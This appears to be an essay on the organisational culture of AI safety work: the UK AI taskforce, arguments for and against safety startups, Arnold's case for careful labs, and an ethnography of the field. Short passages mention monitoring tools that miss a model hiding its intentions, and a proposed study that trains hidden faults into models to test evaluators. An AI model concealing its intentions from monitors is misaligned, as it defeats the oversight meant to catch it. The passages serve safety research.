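In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI with £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and former startup founder, to lead it. The taskforce called itself a startup inside government. Hogarth found only one researcher with frontier AI experience working full time in the department, and recruited others from labs and universities within months. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which is now the AI Security Institute.

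Hiring quickly probably made the government more careful in this case. Officials who don't understand a model can't judge a lab's claim that it is safe, and ordinary civil service recruitment might have taken years to find people who could. The taskforce also had no product to hurry to market. Its main weakness was that it could test models only if the labs agreed. Staff recruited from labs might also be reluctant to criticise them if they hoped to return.

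Other governments followed Britain's example. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national programmes began to support the field. This gives safety researchers an alternative to both investors and donors who own shares in AI labs, although a new government can cut this funding.

### The case for more safety startups

Some people think AI safety needs many more startups. A consultancy that runs its own alignment research argued on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that companies can raise money that would never go to charities, and that founders who take on a small part of the problem can learn from customers whether they are making progress. Most safety startups would fail, but a few might matter enormously, which is also the argument for hits-based giving.

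One objection is that a safety company might accidentally help to make models more capable. Supporters think its contribution would be negligible compared with that of the far larger number of people who already work on capabilities. In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed with the view that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Another objection is that a company might develop methods that work only on today's models. Supporters reply that researchers could probably detect when a method stopped working, and that the failure would be more convincing evidence of danger than theory alone.

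The consultancy has an interest in the outcome, since it helps start such companies and offers them consulting. It concedes that a failure in AI can spread, which makes small experiments riskier than in ordinary engineering. It also concedes that a company that relies on its customers' opinions learns what they believe about safety, which may be wrong.

A bank that buys a monitoring tool will notice if the tool keeps blocking ordinary payments, but it probably won't notice if the tool misses a model that hides its intentions, because nothing will appear to go wrong. The case for startups is therefore strongest for work such as computer security, where attackers soon expose a bad product, and weakest for finding deception in models.

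### Why careful organisations are hard to build

Raymond Arnold works for Lightcone Infrastructure, the small team that runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety. By his own account, the team moves fast and breaks things. It once broke the site's front page with buggy code on Petrov Day, when readers honour a Soviet officer who may have prevented a nuclear war. Arnold was embarrassed but thought little harm had been done. When someone said they would trust Lightcone to develop AGI, he objected that being generally trustworthy is different from having the particular skills such dangerous work requires.

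Arnold worries most about labs that plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and to stop if it becomes too dangerous. Stopping is hard because managers don't know what to give idle staff to do, employees fear for their jobs, and researchers who disagree can take their knowledge to a less careful company. Arnold thinks a lab can overcome these problems only if careful organisation is among its top three priorities. Managers he had spoken to seemed to place it in their top seven, which he thinks amounts to neglecting it.

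He recommends that a new lab stay small until it has a good safety culture and a plan for keeping it as the lab grows. This is nearly the opposite of aiming to grow 10% a week. He also notes that a group of five hospitals in Iowa took about eight years to reduce its serious accidents, and he doubts that labs have that long.

Arnold's evidence is limited. The hospital group published the figures itself, and he admits that he doesn't know exactly what they measure. His claim about priorities rests mostly on a decade of trying to change how groups work. But a reader whose wife had worked in a high-security COVID laboratory described how well-trained staff there put off changing the filters in their protective suits and worked through the night without proper sleep. The reader thought they had relaxed because nothing had gone wrong, and Uber's test driver in Tempe had also had many uneventful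 trips.

Other readers thought Arnold had chosen the wrong model. One pointed to companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars. These companies create new products under commercial pressure, but their testing teams are often larger than their design teams, and testers are rewarded for finding faults. A startup could copy this without spending eight years changing its culture. Another reader argued that companies develop careful habits mostly because regulators force them to, so an unregulated lab is unlikely to develop them.

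### A study of the field's culture

Startups test their assumptions on customers, but safety organisations often have to rely on each other's judgement. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how people in the field come to share beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes their study as an ethnography, meaning the researchers observed a community's practices instead of testing a hypothesis with an experiment. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its members now had influence in companies, universities and governments.

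Shazeda Ahmed explained the study's origins in Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022, before his company FTX collapsed, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some computer science professors accepted grants that freed them from teaching but did not look into the ideas behind the money. Ahmed also described forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. A philosopher asked her whether the field had disclosure rules like those for research funded by tobacco companies, and she thought its habits were closer to the opposite. Open Philanthropy's 2017 decision to stop writing publicly about personal relationships fits her concern.

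A close-knit community can move quickly because its members trust each other, but they may also share blind spots. The study supports the first claim better than the second. It describes how ideas spread, but it doesn't show that those ideas are wrong or that the organisations take greater risks than others, and it wasn't designed to compare startups with other kinds of organisation. Ahmed has since interviewed alignment researchers and presented preliminary findings in a 2025 talk (Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself*).

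Universities offer more outside criticism, but they have blind spots too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), staff at frontier labs said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the dangers of self-improving AI. One participant said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

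### Borrowed forms and borrowed assumptions

An organisation can adopt a startup's methods without its attitude to failure. Each method carries an assumption that usually holds for a startup but may not hold for a safety organisation:

| Method | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hits-based giving | A failed project costs only the money spent on it | The project speeds up dangerous research |
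| A weekly growth target | The number measures progress, and the team can correct a mistake next week | People build careers on bad advice |
| Founder control | The founders judge risks well | The founders are in a hurry and nobody can overrule them |
| Paying customers | Customers can recognise bad work | A lab prefers a test that its model will pass |
| Fast hiring | New staff can learn from small mistakes | Their first mistake is a serious one |

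The British taskforce hired quickly, as startups do, but had no customers. METR refuses money from labs, and Anthropic has venture investors and a trust meant to restrain them. These organisations seem to have recognised at least some of the assumptions behind startup methods. Others avoided the startup form altogether. CHAI is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and ARC is a non-profit. *Math for AI safety* lists both among the field's research institutes, so an organisation doesn't need investors or growth targets to do this work.

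There is very little evidence about whether any of these choices makes an organisation more careful. Most accounts come from the organisations themselves or from people who already had a view about them, and successful organisations are more likely to publish one. For example, 80,000 Hours grew quickly after going through Y Combinator, but nobody knows how quickly it would have grown otherwise.

Researchers could test directly whether dependence on customers weakens evaluators' judgement. They could train a hidden fault into several models and give the same models to evaluators that labs pay and evaluators that refuse payment, without telling either group what to look for. If the paid evaluators reported fewer of the faults, that would be evidence of this effect, though the researchers would also have to allow for differences in skill and budget.
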